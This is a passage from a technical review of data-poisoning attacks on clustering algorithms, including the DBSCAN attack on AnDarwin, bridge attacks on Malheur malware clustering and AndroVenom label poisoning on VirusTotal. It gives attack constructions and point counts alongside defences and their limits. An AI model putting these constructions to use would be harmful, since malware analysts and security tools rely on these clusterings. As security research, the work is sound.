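Single linkage is an easy target because one close pair of points can join two clusters. A defender can choose a linkage that takes more of each cluster into account, or can require a point to have several close neighbours before it can link other points.

### Complete, average and Ward linkage

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest pair of points, so if the defender cuts the dendrogram at height t, no cluster is wider than t. Two clean points more than t apart therefore never end up in the same cluster, however many points an attacker adds. Inserted points can still separate clean points that would otherwise be clustered together, and they can join points from different clusters that lie within t of each other. Under single linkage with a fixed cut height, inserted points can join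 any two clean points but can't separate clean points that were already together.

Suppose the clean data consist of A = {0, 1, 3, 4} and B = {8, 8.5}. Complete linkage joins {0, 1} with {3, 4} at height 4, and A with B only at 8.5. Cutting the dendrogram into two clusters or at height 6 gives A and B.

An attack point at 6, in the middle of the gap, has no effect. It is 2.5 from B (measured to 8.5) and 3 from {3, 4}, so it joins B. The cluster {3, 4} is still 4 from {0, 1} and 5.5 from B, so A forms as before.

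A point at 5.6 does much more harm. It joins {3, 4} at height 2.6 because B is farther away, at 2.9. This widens that half of A. The enlarged group {3, 4, 5.6} is now 5.6 from the other half, {0, 1}, but only 5.5 from B, so it merges with B. The final clusters are {0, 1} and everything else. Of the 15 pairs of clean points, 8 change, as many as if the attacker had merged A and B completely.

With these data, the single point must lie between 5.5 and 5.75. Average and Ward linkage withstand a point at 5.6, but not two points at 5.4 and 5.6. The table shows whether a cut into two clusters still gives A and B.

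| Attack points | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5.6 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5.4, 5.6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5.33, 6.67 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every "no" means the same wrong result, with {0, 1} in one cluster and the other clean points in the second. The evenly spaced bridge in the last row produces this result only under single linkage, while the pair in the row above produces it under every linkage except single. An attacker who prepares for the wrong linkage may therefore achieve nothing, so knowing the algorithm helps the attacker a lot here.

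Mequanint, Pelillo, Biggio and others designed an attack for complete linkage in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (2014). They report that it is effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same kinds of data used in the single-linkage experiments. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attack assumes perfect knowledge. This assumption matters more for complete linkage than for single linkage if the range of useful positions is generally as narrow as in the example.

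Complete linkage has a guarantee that holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Complete Linkage in General Metric Spaces* proves that when it produces k clusters, their largest diameter is at most the smallest possible one times a factor of order k^1.59. This limits how wide the clusters are but does little to constrain which points they contain. In the example with 5.6, complete linkage splits A in half, but the result is well within the guarantee because the wrong cluster has a diameter of 5.5, compared with 4 for the best division into two clusters.

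### Genie: limiting unequal cluster sizes

Some defenders may prefer to repair single linkage, because it finds long or curved clusters that the other linkages break up. Genie, an algorithm that Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena published in 2016, merges the closest clusters, as single linkage does, unless the cluster sizes are too unequal. It measures this inequality with the Gini index, and while the index is above a threshold, often 0.3, every merge has to include one of the smallest clusters.

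Genie helps considerably against the attack by Ackerman and colleagues, in which a few distant points use up the available clusters. Suppose a defender wants two clusters from data that contain two clean clusters of p points each, and an attacker adds a distant clump of q points, with q smaller than p. When three clusters remain, their Gini index is

(p − q) / (2p + q)

When p = 100 and q = 1, the index is 0.49, so Genie has to merge the distant point with its nearest cluster, and the two clean clusters stay separate. The index falls to 0.3 only when q reaches about 0.31p, so the attacker needs at least 31 points, compared with one for single linkage.

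Genie is a good defence against outliers but an unreliable one against bridge points. In the example above, with bridge points at 5.33 and 6.67, the index never exceeds 0.25, so Genie makes the same merges as single linkage and returns the same wrong clusters. It would merge differently if the piece that breaks off A were much smaller than the rest of A, because the piece would then have to rejoin its nearest neighbour.

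### Merging clusters of Android apps under DBSCAN

DBSCAN links only core points, which are points with at least minPts points within distance ε, counting themselves. On the core points alone, it gives the same clusters as single linkage cut at height ε. A bridge has to consist of core points, and a lone point in an empty gap usually has too few neighbours to be a core point.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, showed how to build such bridges and tested them on AnDarwin, the tool for finding plagiarised Android apps. AnDarwin's developers had collected 265,000 apps from 17 markets. They designed the tool to withstand attempts to disguise an app's features, but not attacks on the clustering itself.

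AnDarwin puts copies of an app in the same cluster and then checks who published them. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, AnDarwin infers that at least one of them copied. This rule makes merging very damaging, because an attacker who bridges two clusters that each contain one honest author's apps makes all of those apps look plagiarised. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack because it is meant to make the defender stop trusting the system or waste time on false alarms.

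AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features. It converts the app to Java bytecode, builds a graph of the dependencies inside each method, turns each graph into a vector, and clusters the vectors. Each cluster corresponds to a feature, and an app has that feature if one of its methods falls in the cluster. An attacker can therefore add a feature to an app by including a method that falls in the right cluster. The method need not run, because AnDarwin analyses code without executing it.

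The similarity of two apps X and Y is the Jaccard similarity, |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if this is at least T, so T plays the role of ε. Suppose the attacker wants to connect two apps with N features each and none in common. Each bridge app replaces a fraction x of the first app's features with features from the second. Consecutive apps then share N(1 − x) features out of N(1 + x), and setting their similarity to exactly T gives

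(1 − x) / (1 + x) = T, so x = (1 − T) / (1 + T)

Replacing everything takes 1/x steps, and the last step arrives at the second app itself. The number of bridge apps is therefore

(1 + T) / (1 − T) − 1

The formula gives 2 bridge apps for T = 0.5, 8 for T = 0.8 and 18 for T = 0.9. Crussell and Kegelmeyer present it as an upper bound, and an attacker can sometimes use fewer apps by adding the second target's features before removing the first's. At T = 0.9, each app can contain all the features of the previous one plus about 11% more. Seven such steps produce an app with all the features of both targets, and seven more remove the features of the first. This route needs 13 bridge apps instead of 18.

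If one target has many more features than the other, the attacker first has to enlarge the smaller one. According to Crussell and Kegelmeyer's *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio. At T = 0.8, an app can grow by a quarter at each step, so going from 100 features to 1,000 takes 11 steps.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer drew 273 of AnDarwin's clusters at random, containing 1,394 apps. They added bridges to merge the clusters and compared nine merging orders, including random order, largest clusters first and most similar clusters first. Their graphs follow the damage up to about 1,200 bridge apps, nearly as many as the real apps. Far fewer were enough to do serious harm, because even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy fell much faster when they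 started with the clusters that contained the largest number of original apps than when they merged at random.

The choice of score also affected how bad the attack looked. The adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings pair by pair and corrects for chance, fell much more than AMI. A score based on pairs falls quickly when large clusters merge.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer computed all the similarities once and didn't rerun the clustering while designing the bridges, so a bridge could have accidentally connected to a third cluster. To check for this, they added the bridges one at a time and counted the clusters after each addition. The count should fall by one each time. They found no accidental merges, probably because apps have few features in common. With denser data, accidental merges could reduce the number of bridges the attack needs.

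The attack fragments clusters very little. With ε and minPts fixed, an added point can turn clean points into core points but can't stop a core point from being one, so core points that shared a cluster still share one. Only border points, which lie within ε of a core point but are not core points themselves, may switch clusters.

### How much does a higher minPts cost the attacker?

For minPts of 2 or 3, an evenly spaced bridge works unchanged, because each point has one neighbour on either side and also counts itself. For higher odd values, Crussell and Kegelmeyer space the apps more closely, so that each has k = (minPts − 1)/2 neighbours on each side, by replacing T in the formula with its k-th root, T′. With T = 0.8, and rounding up, the attacker needs 8 apps for minPts = 3, 17 for 5, 26 for 7 and 89 for 21. The attacker may also need up to 2 · minPts more apps if the two target apps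 are not already core points.

Grouping the bridge points at a few locations can take fewer points than spacing them evenly, as an example with ordinary distances shows. Let ε = 1.5 and let the clusters be 4 apart, as in the single-linkage example. Assume that the two facing points are already core points and that no other clean point is within reach of the bridge. The attacker chooses two locations that divide the gap into three hops of about 1.33 and puts several identical or nearly identical points at each. Every attack point is then within ε of all the others and of one clean point, so they are all core points if there are at least minPts − 1 of them. The bridge therefore needs minPts − 1 points, or 2 if that is more.

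If the gap widens to 12, a bridge needs seven locations, 1.5 apart. The attacker can put one point at each of the first, third, fifth and seventh locations and minPts − 2 points at each of the others. Every location then has at least minPts points within ε, and the attacker has inserted 3 · minPts − 2 points in total. No arrangement along the line uses fewer points, because any bridge across this gap contains three core points whose neighbourhoods don't overlap, and at most two of those neighbourhoods include a clean point.

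| minPts | Attack points for a gap of 4 | Attack points for a gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 9 | 28 |
| 20 | 19 | 58 |
| 50 | 49 | 148 |

The number of points needed to build a bridge rises in proportion to minPts. A wide gap takes roughly minPts/3 points for each length of ε, and no value of minPts makes a bridge impossible. As with single linkage, the number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so 148 attack points would be a large share of 1,000 points but a negligible share of a million.

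Raising minPts also hurts the defender, because a group with fewer than minPts points has no core point and DBSCAN marks all of it as noise. The AnDarwin clusters in the test averaged about five apps, so a minPts of 10 would have erased a typical cluster while a bridge still needed only a few dozen apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer likewise conclude that stricter settings make the attack harder but cause the tool to miss plagiarised apps. They also propose finding and removing the bridge apps as a separate defence.

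Random sampling might also increase the number of points an attacker needs. *Faster DBSCAN via subsampled similarity queries* proposes a variant of DBSCAN that, to save time, checks only a random selection of pairs, sometimes as few as 0.1%. A thin bridge depends on a few particular pairs, so it would rarely survive this sampling. But with 100 attack points at each location, there are 10,000 pairs between neighbouring locations, and about ten of them would remain at that rate. The proof that the variant finds the right clusters relies on statistical assumptions about the data, which an attacker's points need not satisfy.

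### Core distance and HDBSCAN*

DBSCAN applies one ε to the whole dataset, although some clusters may be much denser than others. HDBSCAN* avoids this by building a full hierarchy. It begins with the core distance of each point x, which is the distance from x to its m-th nearest neighbour. Here m is the value of minPts, and x counts as its own first neighbour. A small core distance means that x lies in a dense region. The mutual reachability distance between two points is then

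d_mr(x, y) = max{ core(x), core(y), ‖x − y‖ }

HDBSCAN* runs single linkage with mutual reachability distance instead of the ordinary distance. Two points in a sparse region count as far apart even if they nearly touch, because their core distances are large.

With minPts = 1, every core distance is zero and d_mr is the ordinary distance, which is why Villani and colleagues observe that HDBSCAN* can then mimic single linkage. With minPts = 2, the core distance is the distance to the nearest other point, which can't be greater than ‖x − y‖, so d_mr is still ‖x − y‖ and all merges happen at the same heights as before. The density requirement begins to affect merges only at minPts = 3.

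In a long bridge with evenly spaced points a distance h apart, each point has two neighbours at distance h, two at 2h, and so on. For minPts = 5, the core distance is 2h, so the bridge joins the clusters at height 2h instead of h. For minPts = 11, the height is 5h. The attacker can bring the height back to h by using (minPts − 1)/2 times as many hops, the same factor as in the attack on DBSCAN. The attacker can also put minPts identical points at each location, which makes their core distances zero, so the hops inside the bridge count at their ordinary length.

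HDBSCAN* also has an advantage over DBSCAN because it chooses branches of the hierarchy that persist over a wide range of heights, instead of cutting it at a single height. If a bridge is much sparser than the clusters it connects, it breaks at a height where both clusters are still whole, and the algorithm may well report them separately. An attacker therefore has to make the bridge almost as dense as the clusters, whereas under DBSCAN it only has to be dense enough for one known ε. HDBSCAN* is still not immune. Villani and colleagues illustrate their attack, Sonic, with a small dataset in which moving two points makes HDBSCAN* merge two of three clusters.

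### What do the guarantees for robust methods cover?

Two theoretical results guarantee that a hierarchical method will find the right clusters despite stray points, but under very different assumptions about where those points come from.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's *Rates of convergence for the cluster tree* (2010) analyses robust single linkage, a close relative of HDBSCAN*. For each radius r, the method keeps only the points whose k-th nearest neighbour lies within r, and links two of them if they are at most αr apart. The connected pieces are the clusters at that radius. With k = 2 and α = 1, this is ordinary single linkage. The paper's theorem requires α between √2 and 2.

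In this analysis, the data are independent random draws from a probability density in d dimensions, and the true clusters are regions of high density with valleys between them. Suppose two regions are separated by a valley of some minimum width, throughout which the density is at most (1 − η) times the lowest density in either region. If k is on the order of (d log n)/η² and the sample size n is large enough, with high probability there is a radius at which each region's sample points are connected and the two regions are separate. Ordinary single linkage has no such guarantee in two or more dimensions, since random points in the valley can form a chain.

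The theorem protects only against chains that arise by chance. Random draws are very unlikely to put k points close together in a valley, but an attacker can put them there deliberately. The recommended k grows with log n, so when the dataset grows from 10,000 points to a million, k rises by only about half, and the share of the data that an attacker needs to fill one neighbourhood shrinks. A defender could instead set k to a fixed share of the data, such as 1%. Filling an empty neighbourhood would then take about 1% of the data, but the method would no longer find clusters smaller than that.

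The second result, from *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (Balcan, Liang and Gupta, 2014), assumes a condition called the good neighbourhood property instead of random data. If a point x belongs to a true cluster with s members, all but αn of the s points most similar to x must also belong to that cluster, where n is the number of points and α is now a small error rate. In an extended version, a share ν of the points can be arbitrarily bad, and the condition has to hold only among the rest.

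Even a tiny α defeats the standard linkages. In Balcan, Liang and Gupta's example, documents fall into topics such as algorithms, complexity, squash and billiards. Each document has one misleading neighbour, with which it has a similarity of 1. Documents on algorithms are paired with documents on squash, those on complexity with those on billiards, and so on. Single, average and complete linkage all join these pairs in their first n/2 merges, so every later cluster mixes computing with sport. An attacker couldn't reproduce this by inserting points, because inserting a point doesn't change how similar two clean documents are. The example applies to errors in the similarities themselves, or to an attacker who can alter existing records.

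Their own algorithm merges groups based on how many near neighbours the points have in common, and uses medians so that a few odd points can't determine the outcome. If every true cluster is several times larger than (α + ν)n, the resulting hierarchy contains a clustering that misplaces at most a fraction ν of the points.

This guarantee covers deliberately placed points. The condition does not restrict how the bad points arose, so all of the attacker's points can count towards ν, wherever they are. As long as the clean data satisfy the condition and the attacker's share stays small compared with the smallest cluster, no arrangement of bridge points can merge two large clusters. A successful attack must then control a share of the whole dataset, whereas a fixed number of points is enough against single linkage or DBSCAN.

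However, the clean data must satisfy the condition, and long clusters often don't. For example, two strings of 100 points each might have neighbouring points 1 apart and a gap of 4 between the end of one string and the start of the other. For the last point of the first string, 48 of the 100 nearest points (counting itself) belong to the second string. So αn is at least 48, nearly half the size of a cluster, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Single linkage separates the clean strings perfectly, but three bridge points in the gap are enough to make them one unbroken string.

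## Can bridge points be built from real malware?

To place a bridge point in a malware collection, an attacker has to find a program that produces the right feature values when the defender analyses it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it can be hard because many lists of values match no working program. The 2013 malware test averaged the web-traffic features of two samples without checking whether any program could produce the result. Biggio and colleagues studied the problem in 2014 in a case study of Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters malware by its behaviour.

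### Why analysts group malware by behaviour

Malware writers can easily make copies of one program look different. For example, a tool called a packer compresses or encrypts the code, and the program unpacks itself only when it runs, so an analyst learns little from comparing the files. *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2011) instead compares what the programs do when they run. Each program runs in a sandbox, a controlled environment that intercepts system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as moving a file. Variants of one family often change the same system files, and this behavior is harder to hide than code.

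Behaviour can also separate samples that antivirus products give the same name. Rieck and colleagues clustered 33,698 programs that the security company Sunbelt Software collected in the first week of August 2009. In three of the ten largest clusters, the most common label from Kaspersky's scanner was Basun. All the Basun samples contacted the same host, but some then failed to communicate, some fetched Windows updates, and others connected to malicious websites.

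### How Malheur turns a program into a point

Malheur implements the method of Rieck and colleagues in four steps:

1. It takes the sandbox's log of a program as a sequence of coded system calls. At level 1 of the coding, an entry gives only the kind of call, such as "move file". Higher levels add the call's arguments, beginning with stable ones such as directory names.
2. It slides a window of length q along the sequence. Each distinct run of q calls, called a q-gram, is a feature. Its value is 1 if the run occurs anywhere in the log and 0 if it doesn't.
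3. It scales the vector to length 1, so that programs with long and short logs remain comparable.
4. It clusters the vectors hierarchically and stops merging when the two closest clusters are farther apart than a cutoff distance.

For example, if a log contains the calls 1, 2, 1, 2 and q = 2, the possible q-grams are 11, 12, 21 and 22. Only 12 and 21 occur, so the vector is (0, 1, 1, 0), or (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) after scaling. With q = 1, the features record only whether each call occurs, not their order.

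If X and Z are the sets of features that two programs have, the distance between the programs is

d(X, Z) = √(2 − 2 · |X ∩ Z| / √(|X| · |Z|))

The distance between two programs ranges from 0 if they have the same features to √2, about 1.41, if they have no features in common. Two programs that each use 20 different calls and share 15 of them are 0.71 apart.

### Turning a point back into a program

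Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add features but not remove them. Each attack sample starts as a copy of a real malware sample and keeps all of its system calls, so in principle it can still do whatever the original did. They impose this rule because a collector might discard a file that shows no malicious behaviour, and the attack would then fail. The attack sample doesn't otherwise need to do any harm, since its purpose is to spoil the grouping of the other samples.

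The attacker can't use the ordinary midpoint between two samples, because Malheur produces only vectors of length 1. For example, the midpoint between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. With two features, a program's vector can only be (0, 1), (1, 0) or, if it has both features, (1/√2, 1/√2). The last is equally far from the other two, so it is the best bridge available.

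When there are more features, Biggio and colleagues copy whichever of the two samples has fewer of them. They then add features that only the other sample has, until the copy is as close to equidistant from both as possible. Starting from the larger sample could leave nothing to add, because it may already contain every feature of the smaller one.

An ordinary midpoint halves the gap between two samples, but a point built by adding features shortens it by less. In the two-feature example, the samples are 1.41 apart and the bridge lies 0.77 from each. If two programs have the same number of calls, the equidistant point is the one with all the calls of both. The table shows where that point lies when each program has 20 calls, and whether it joins the two programs under single linkage at the two cutoffs Biggio and colleagues used.

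| Calls in common | Distance between the samples | Half that distance | Distance from each sample to the attack point | Joined at cutoff 0.49? | Joined at cutoff 0.63? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.46 | yes | yes |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.56 | no | yes |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | no | no |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.77 | no | no |

At a cutoff of 0.49, one attack point can join two equally large samples that are up to about 0.76 apart, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary midpoint. If the samples are more than about 0.76 apart, the attack point joins neither and forms its own cluster, unless it lies near something else.

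Distance here grows roughly with the square root of the number of features in which two programs differ, so halving the number of differences shortens the distance by only about 30%. Bridging a wide gap therefore takes more attack points than it would if they could be placed along a straight line.

Under the rule Biggio and colleagues describe, the constructed point can't lie farther from either sample than the samples lie from each other, although they warn that this may sometimes happen. The point is a copy of one sample with features of the other added. Each added feature brings the copy closer to the other sample, and even a copy that has received all of them is no farther from its original than the other sample is. A bridge fails when a hop is longer than the cutoff, which can happen even if the hop is shorter than the distance between the two samples.

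### Merging the clusters of two malware collections

Biggio and colleagues tested their attacks on two collections. The older one has 3,131 samples, collected over three years up to August 2009. These almost certainly come only from Malheur's reference set, although Biggio and colleagues say the collection also includes seven daily sets of newly found malware. Rieck and colleagues count 3,133 programs in the reference set alone and 33,698 in the daily sets. The reference set is tidier than an everyday collection because Rieck and colleagues included only samples whose family a majority of six antivirus products agreed on, and left out families with fewer than 20 samples.

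The newer collection has 657 samples from 2013, in five groups named after Kaspersky's labels. Two of the names, which cover 249 samples, are generic labels such as "Trojan.Win32.Generic" and don't identify a family in the usual sense.

The experiment used level 1 of the coding and q = 1, which gave 85 features for the older data and 78 for the newer. Biggio and colleagues split each collection at random into two halves, used one to find the cutoff with the highest F-measure, and then attacked the clustering of the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The cutoff was 0.49 for the older data and 0.63 for the newer. Two programs with the same number of calls must share at least 88% of them to be within the cutoff for the older data, and at least about 80% for the newer.

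The paper also mentions the 2013 rule that picks the least damaging cut, but its results and its description of the experiment both suggest that the experiment used a fixed cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, added points can only merge clean clusters.

On the older data, the clean samples formed 40 clusters. Bridge (Best), which reruns the clustering to score each candidate, reduced the number of clusters to 5 when attack samples made up 2% of the data. At 5%, everything was in one cluster. Half the collection is about 1,565 samples, so 2% is a little over 30 attack samples, and each removed about one cluster. Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard), which save computing time by estimating the damage, needed slightly more samples for a similar result.

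When everything is in one cluster, precision equals the largest family's share of the data, which is about 10% in the reference set, so the F-measure drops to about 0.17.

Biggio and colleagues also tried a version of the attack, F-measure (Best), that chooses the candidate that lowers the F-measure most. It did about as well as Bridge (Best). Since the F-measure depends on the true family names and d_c doesn't, knowing the families gave the attacker little or no advantage.

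Copying a random malware sample and adding random features had no effect on either collection, because the copies were too far from the existing clusters. Trying several random candidates and keeping the best one worked only slightly better.

On the newer data, the bridge attacks stalled before they had merged everything because the remaining candidates lay too far from the samples they were meant to join. Biggio and colleagues suspect that with fewer features, the attacker had fewer ways to build a suitable point. They suggest studying whether a restricted feature set would make clustering more robust.

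This explanation is weak because 78 features are only slightly fewer than 85. The cutoff was also higher on the newer data, which makes a gap of a given width easier to bridge. The remaining clusters may have been farther apart, or the attack may have needed several points for one bridge, which a search that adds one point at a time handles badly. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the number of features while keeping the samples the same.

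The stalled attack still did a lot of damage. Bridge (Best) reached the d_c of 250 discussed earlier, which means that about 31,250 of the 53,956 pairs changed. If the attack only merged clusters, the two samples in each of these pairs ended up in the same cluster. That requires one cluster with at least 191 of the 329 samples, more than half of the collection.

The newer data clustered poorly even before poisoning. In the graphs of Biggio and colleagues, the F-measure for this collection stays between 0.52 and 0.72, while Rieck and colleagues had reached 0.95 on the reference set with Malheur's own settings. The generic labels may explain part of the difference, since samples that share one need not behave alike.

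### How far the test was from normal use

Biggio and colleagues don't report building or running any attack programs. They changed feature vectors under a rule meant to ensure that a matching program could exist. A real program might crash after the change or behave differently in the defender's sandbox. The experiment therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't demonstrate, that malware can serve as bridge points.

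The attacker also had perfect knowledge. They copied samples from the half of the data that the defender was clustering, and they knew the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues note that a real attacker could estimate the cutoff and deliberately estimate low, but would then need more attack samples. The researchers left attacks where the attacker has only substitute data for future work.

Malheur's simplest features are single system calls. But Rieck and colleagues used q = 2 in their experiments, and for unknown malware they chose level 2, which they consider resistant to simple evasion. With those settings, 1,000 logs can produce more than 100,000 features. One inserted call then affects several q-grams, so an attacker can't always add features one by one. Rieck and colleagues also argue that imitating another family at this level requires calls with valid arguments, which means actually carrying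 out malicious actions.

Biggio and colleagues, including Rieck, don't expect these settings to stop a skilled attacker. They cite earlier intrusion detection research in which attackers produced artificial sequences of system calls. Having to carry out malicious actions may not deter a malware writer. But neither paper measured how much the number of attack samples would rise with longer q-grams.

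The choice of clustering method probably matters more. In normal use, Malheur first selects a small set of representative samples, called prototypes. It repeatedly picks the sample farthest from the prototypes chosen so far, until every sample lies within a set distance of a prototype. It then clusters the prototypes with complete linkage and assigns every other sample to the cluster of its nearest prototype. Biggio and colleagues turned the prototypes off and used single linkage. They acknowledge that they would have had to revise the attack substantially if they had used prototypes.

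Complete linkage limits the width of a cluster to the cutoff, so the older collection could not have collapsed into one cluster under Malheur's normal method, as long as at least two prototypes were farther apart than the cutoff. Attack points might still have split clusters and attached the pieces to neighbouring ones. Rieck and colleagues found that using prototypes barely reduced accuracy, so users had little reason to turn them off.

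Malheur can also process new samples in daily batches. A sample close enough to a prototype of a known cluster joins that cluster, and the tool clusters only the samples left over. In one week of August 2009, 22,472 of the 33,698 programs joined known clusters this way. Because Malheur doesn't compare old clusters with each other again, a bridge that arrives later can't merge them. An attacker would have to get the bridge into a batch in which both families were still unknown. The 2014 experiment put all samples into one batch, which makes the attack easier.

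### How analysts cluster malware today

Single linkage on system calls is not typical of malware clustering today. Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent research in *Malware Clustering in the Wild* and found that k-means is the most common algorithm. Density-based and hierarchical methods have become more common since about 2020. In one of the larger projects they describe, researchers used HDBSCAN to cluster more than 600,000 ransomware samples by the Windows functions each file imports and other file metadata. They then derived signatures for whole families from the clusters. An attacker who merged two families in such a system could spoil the signatures for both, but would have to manipulate these features instead of system calls and make the bridge dense enough for HDBSCAN to join the families.

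Many of the surveyed studies now use clustering to organise a collection before training a supervised classifier on it, rather than treating the clusters as the final result. An error in the clusters would then affect users through the classifier, and its effect would depend on how much the classifier relies on the clusters.

Most studies in the survey use thousands or tens of thousands of samples, while security companies may receive millions of files a day. Exact hierarchical clustering is too slow for that volume. Rieck and colleagues needed 100 minutes to cluster their 33,698 logs exactly, and the time grows at least with the square of the number of logs. A million logs would have taken about two months on the same machine. Large systems therefore have to use approximations, as Malheur does with its prototypes. The 2014 experiment provides no evidence about how well bridge points work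 against them.

*Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) reports that most research on malware clustering assumes another system has already filtered out the harmless files. The study examines the harder task of clustering all incoming files. An unfiltered collection could be easier to poison, because an attacker could build bridge points from harmless programs. Biggio and colleagues made every attack sample a copy of real malware so that it would get past such a filter.

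VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes rules that let analysts search sandbox logs for programs launched by a given program. Malheur's features at level 1 with q = 1 don't record which program launched another, so a bridge built for those features might stand out to an analyst who looked at the full log.

### Have attackers polluted malware collections?

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack that merged malware clusters. Raguvir S and colleagues call malware designed to evade or poison clustering an emerging concern and list it as a topic for future research. There is better evidence for the first step of such an attack, getting misleading files into a source that analysts trust.

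Harmless files sometimes get into a malware collection without any attacker. One of the ten largest clusters that Rieck and colleagues found in the malware from August 2009 consisted of harmless self-extracting archives made with tools such as WinZip. These archives had passed every earlier filter, but they did no damage because Malheur put them in a cluster of their own.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case at VirusTotal in which researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had deliberately used a program to generate many mutated versions of one ransomware file. Some versions couldn't run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the same ransomware family. The entry classifies the case as poisoning but doesn't identify a model or clustering system that the files damaged.

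A similar episode in 2012 had wider effects. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and several antivirus companies then wrongly flagged harmless files as malicious. Leading companies met privately in October 2013 to discuss the attacks and still didn't know who was behind them. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by former Kaspersky employees that the company had itself used doctored files to trick its rivals. Kaspersky denied this and said that a third party had also misled it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Based on interviews with the head of Dr.Web, a competitor, Krebs on Security (2015) reported that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that accepted shared malware intelligence without checking it.

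These accounts all concern detection. Reuters noted that the damage was hard to assess because antivirus software also raises false alarms for other reasons. However, the accounts do show that companies acted on shared files without checking them properly.

In 2026, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues tested this weakness in *Trust Under Siege*. Their method, AndroVenom, alters harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines mistake them for malware, but the apps remain harmless. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, which flagged every one. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged an app, and the results consistently pointed to the malware family the researchers had chosen. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the misleading content, and VirusTotal flagged none. They labelled the 160 uploads as research and later had them deleted.

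To avoid polluting public data further, Lan and colleagues simulated the next stage, in which someone trains a malware detector on the mislabelled apps. They used about 32,000 training apps and five detectors, each set to flag at most 1 in 1,000 harmless apps. When 1% of the training apps had false labels, the worst-affected detector caught 43% of malware instead of 55%. The other four lost between 1 and 4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

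Attacks on a single app needed far less data. When the detectors were allowed to flag 1 in 100 harmless apps, five mislabelled variants of the TikTok app, 0.015% of the training data, made four of the five detectors flag the real app in every run. The fifth flagged it in 80% of runs. At the stricter setting of 1 in 1,000, five variants had no effect on two of the detectors.

AndroVenom attacks supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples, by making the labels wrong. Clustering doesn't use labels. In the general version of the attack, Lan and colleagues also chose changes that the detectors' feature extraction ignores, so an altered app has the same feature vector as the original. A bridge point, however, needs features that place it between two clusters. The experiment is therefore evidence that an attacker can get harmless files into a malware collection under a chosen family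 name, but not that those files could merge clusters.

False labels might still affect clustering by changing the cutoff, which both Rieck and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues chose by comparing clusters with antivirus labels. If an attacker could make two separate families carry the same label in the calibration data, the best-scoring cutoff might rise, and a single bridge point could then connect clusters that are farther apart. Neither the Malheur experiments nor AndroVenom tested this.

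## Why can one distant point ruin k-means, and how far does trimming help?

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better than single linkage. This is plausible because adding one ordinary point hardly moves the mean of a large cluster. The question matters because k-means is the most common algorithm in the malware research that Raguvir S and colleagues surveyed.

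Suppose a defender uses k-means to split six points on a line, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, into two clusters. The best solution is A = {0, 1, 2} and B = {10, 11, 12}, with centres at 1 and 11. Each cluster adds 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 to the total squared distance φ, so φ = 4 before any points are inserted.

An attacker cannot merge A and B by inserting bridge points at 6, however many they use. With q points there, the best solution assigns all of them to either A or B, and its sum of squared distances is 4 + 75q/(3 + q). This sum stays below 79 and, for every q, is smaller than that of any grouping that puts points of A and B in the same cluster.

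### A distant point gets its own centre

Now suppose the attacker adds a single point z, far to the right. If it joins B, the total cost is

4 + 0.75(z − 11)²

If the distant point forms its own cluster, all six real points must share the other centre, at 6, and the cost is 36 + 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 36 = 154. The two costs are equal at z ≈ 25.1, and beyond that the best solution merges A and B.

Lloyd's local search doesn't always find the best solution. Biggio and colleagues remark that k-means depends so much on its starting centres that it is almost impossible to predict reliably how its output will change. This example is small enough that we can still work out the outcomes. For z between 25.1 and 43, the search stops if it reaches the clean clusters, although merging them would give a lower sum of squared distances. Above 43, the clean clusters are no longer stable. With z = 44, the centre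 of B's cluster moves to 19.25, which leaves the point 10 closer to A's centre. Once 10 has switched, the centres are at 3.25 and 22.33, so 11 and 12 switch too. Every run with z above 43 ends with z alone in its cluster, whatever the starting centres.

At z = 30, the result depends on the starting points. Of the 21 possible pairs, 12 lead to the clean clusters. The six pairs that include 30 all merge A and B, and the other three also give a wrong result. People often run k-means many times and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centers. Here that helps the attacker, because the sum is 275 for the clean clusters and 154 for the merged ones.

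A popular way to choose starting centres makes this worse. The k-means++ method of Arthur and Vassilvitskii picks the first centre uniformly at random, then picks each further centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre chosen so far. If the first centre is a real point x, the second is z with probability

(z − x)² / ((z − x)² + S)

where S is the sum of squared distances from x to the other real points, at most 370 in this example. As z moves away, the probability approaches 1. The table includes the cases in which z is itself the first centre.

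| Position of the added point | Chance that it is a starting centre, uniform choice | Chance under k-means++ |
|---|---|---|
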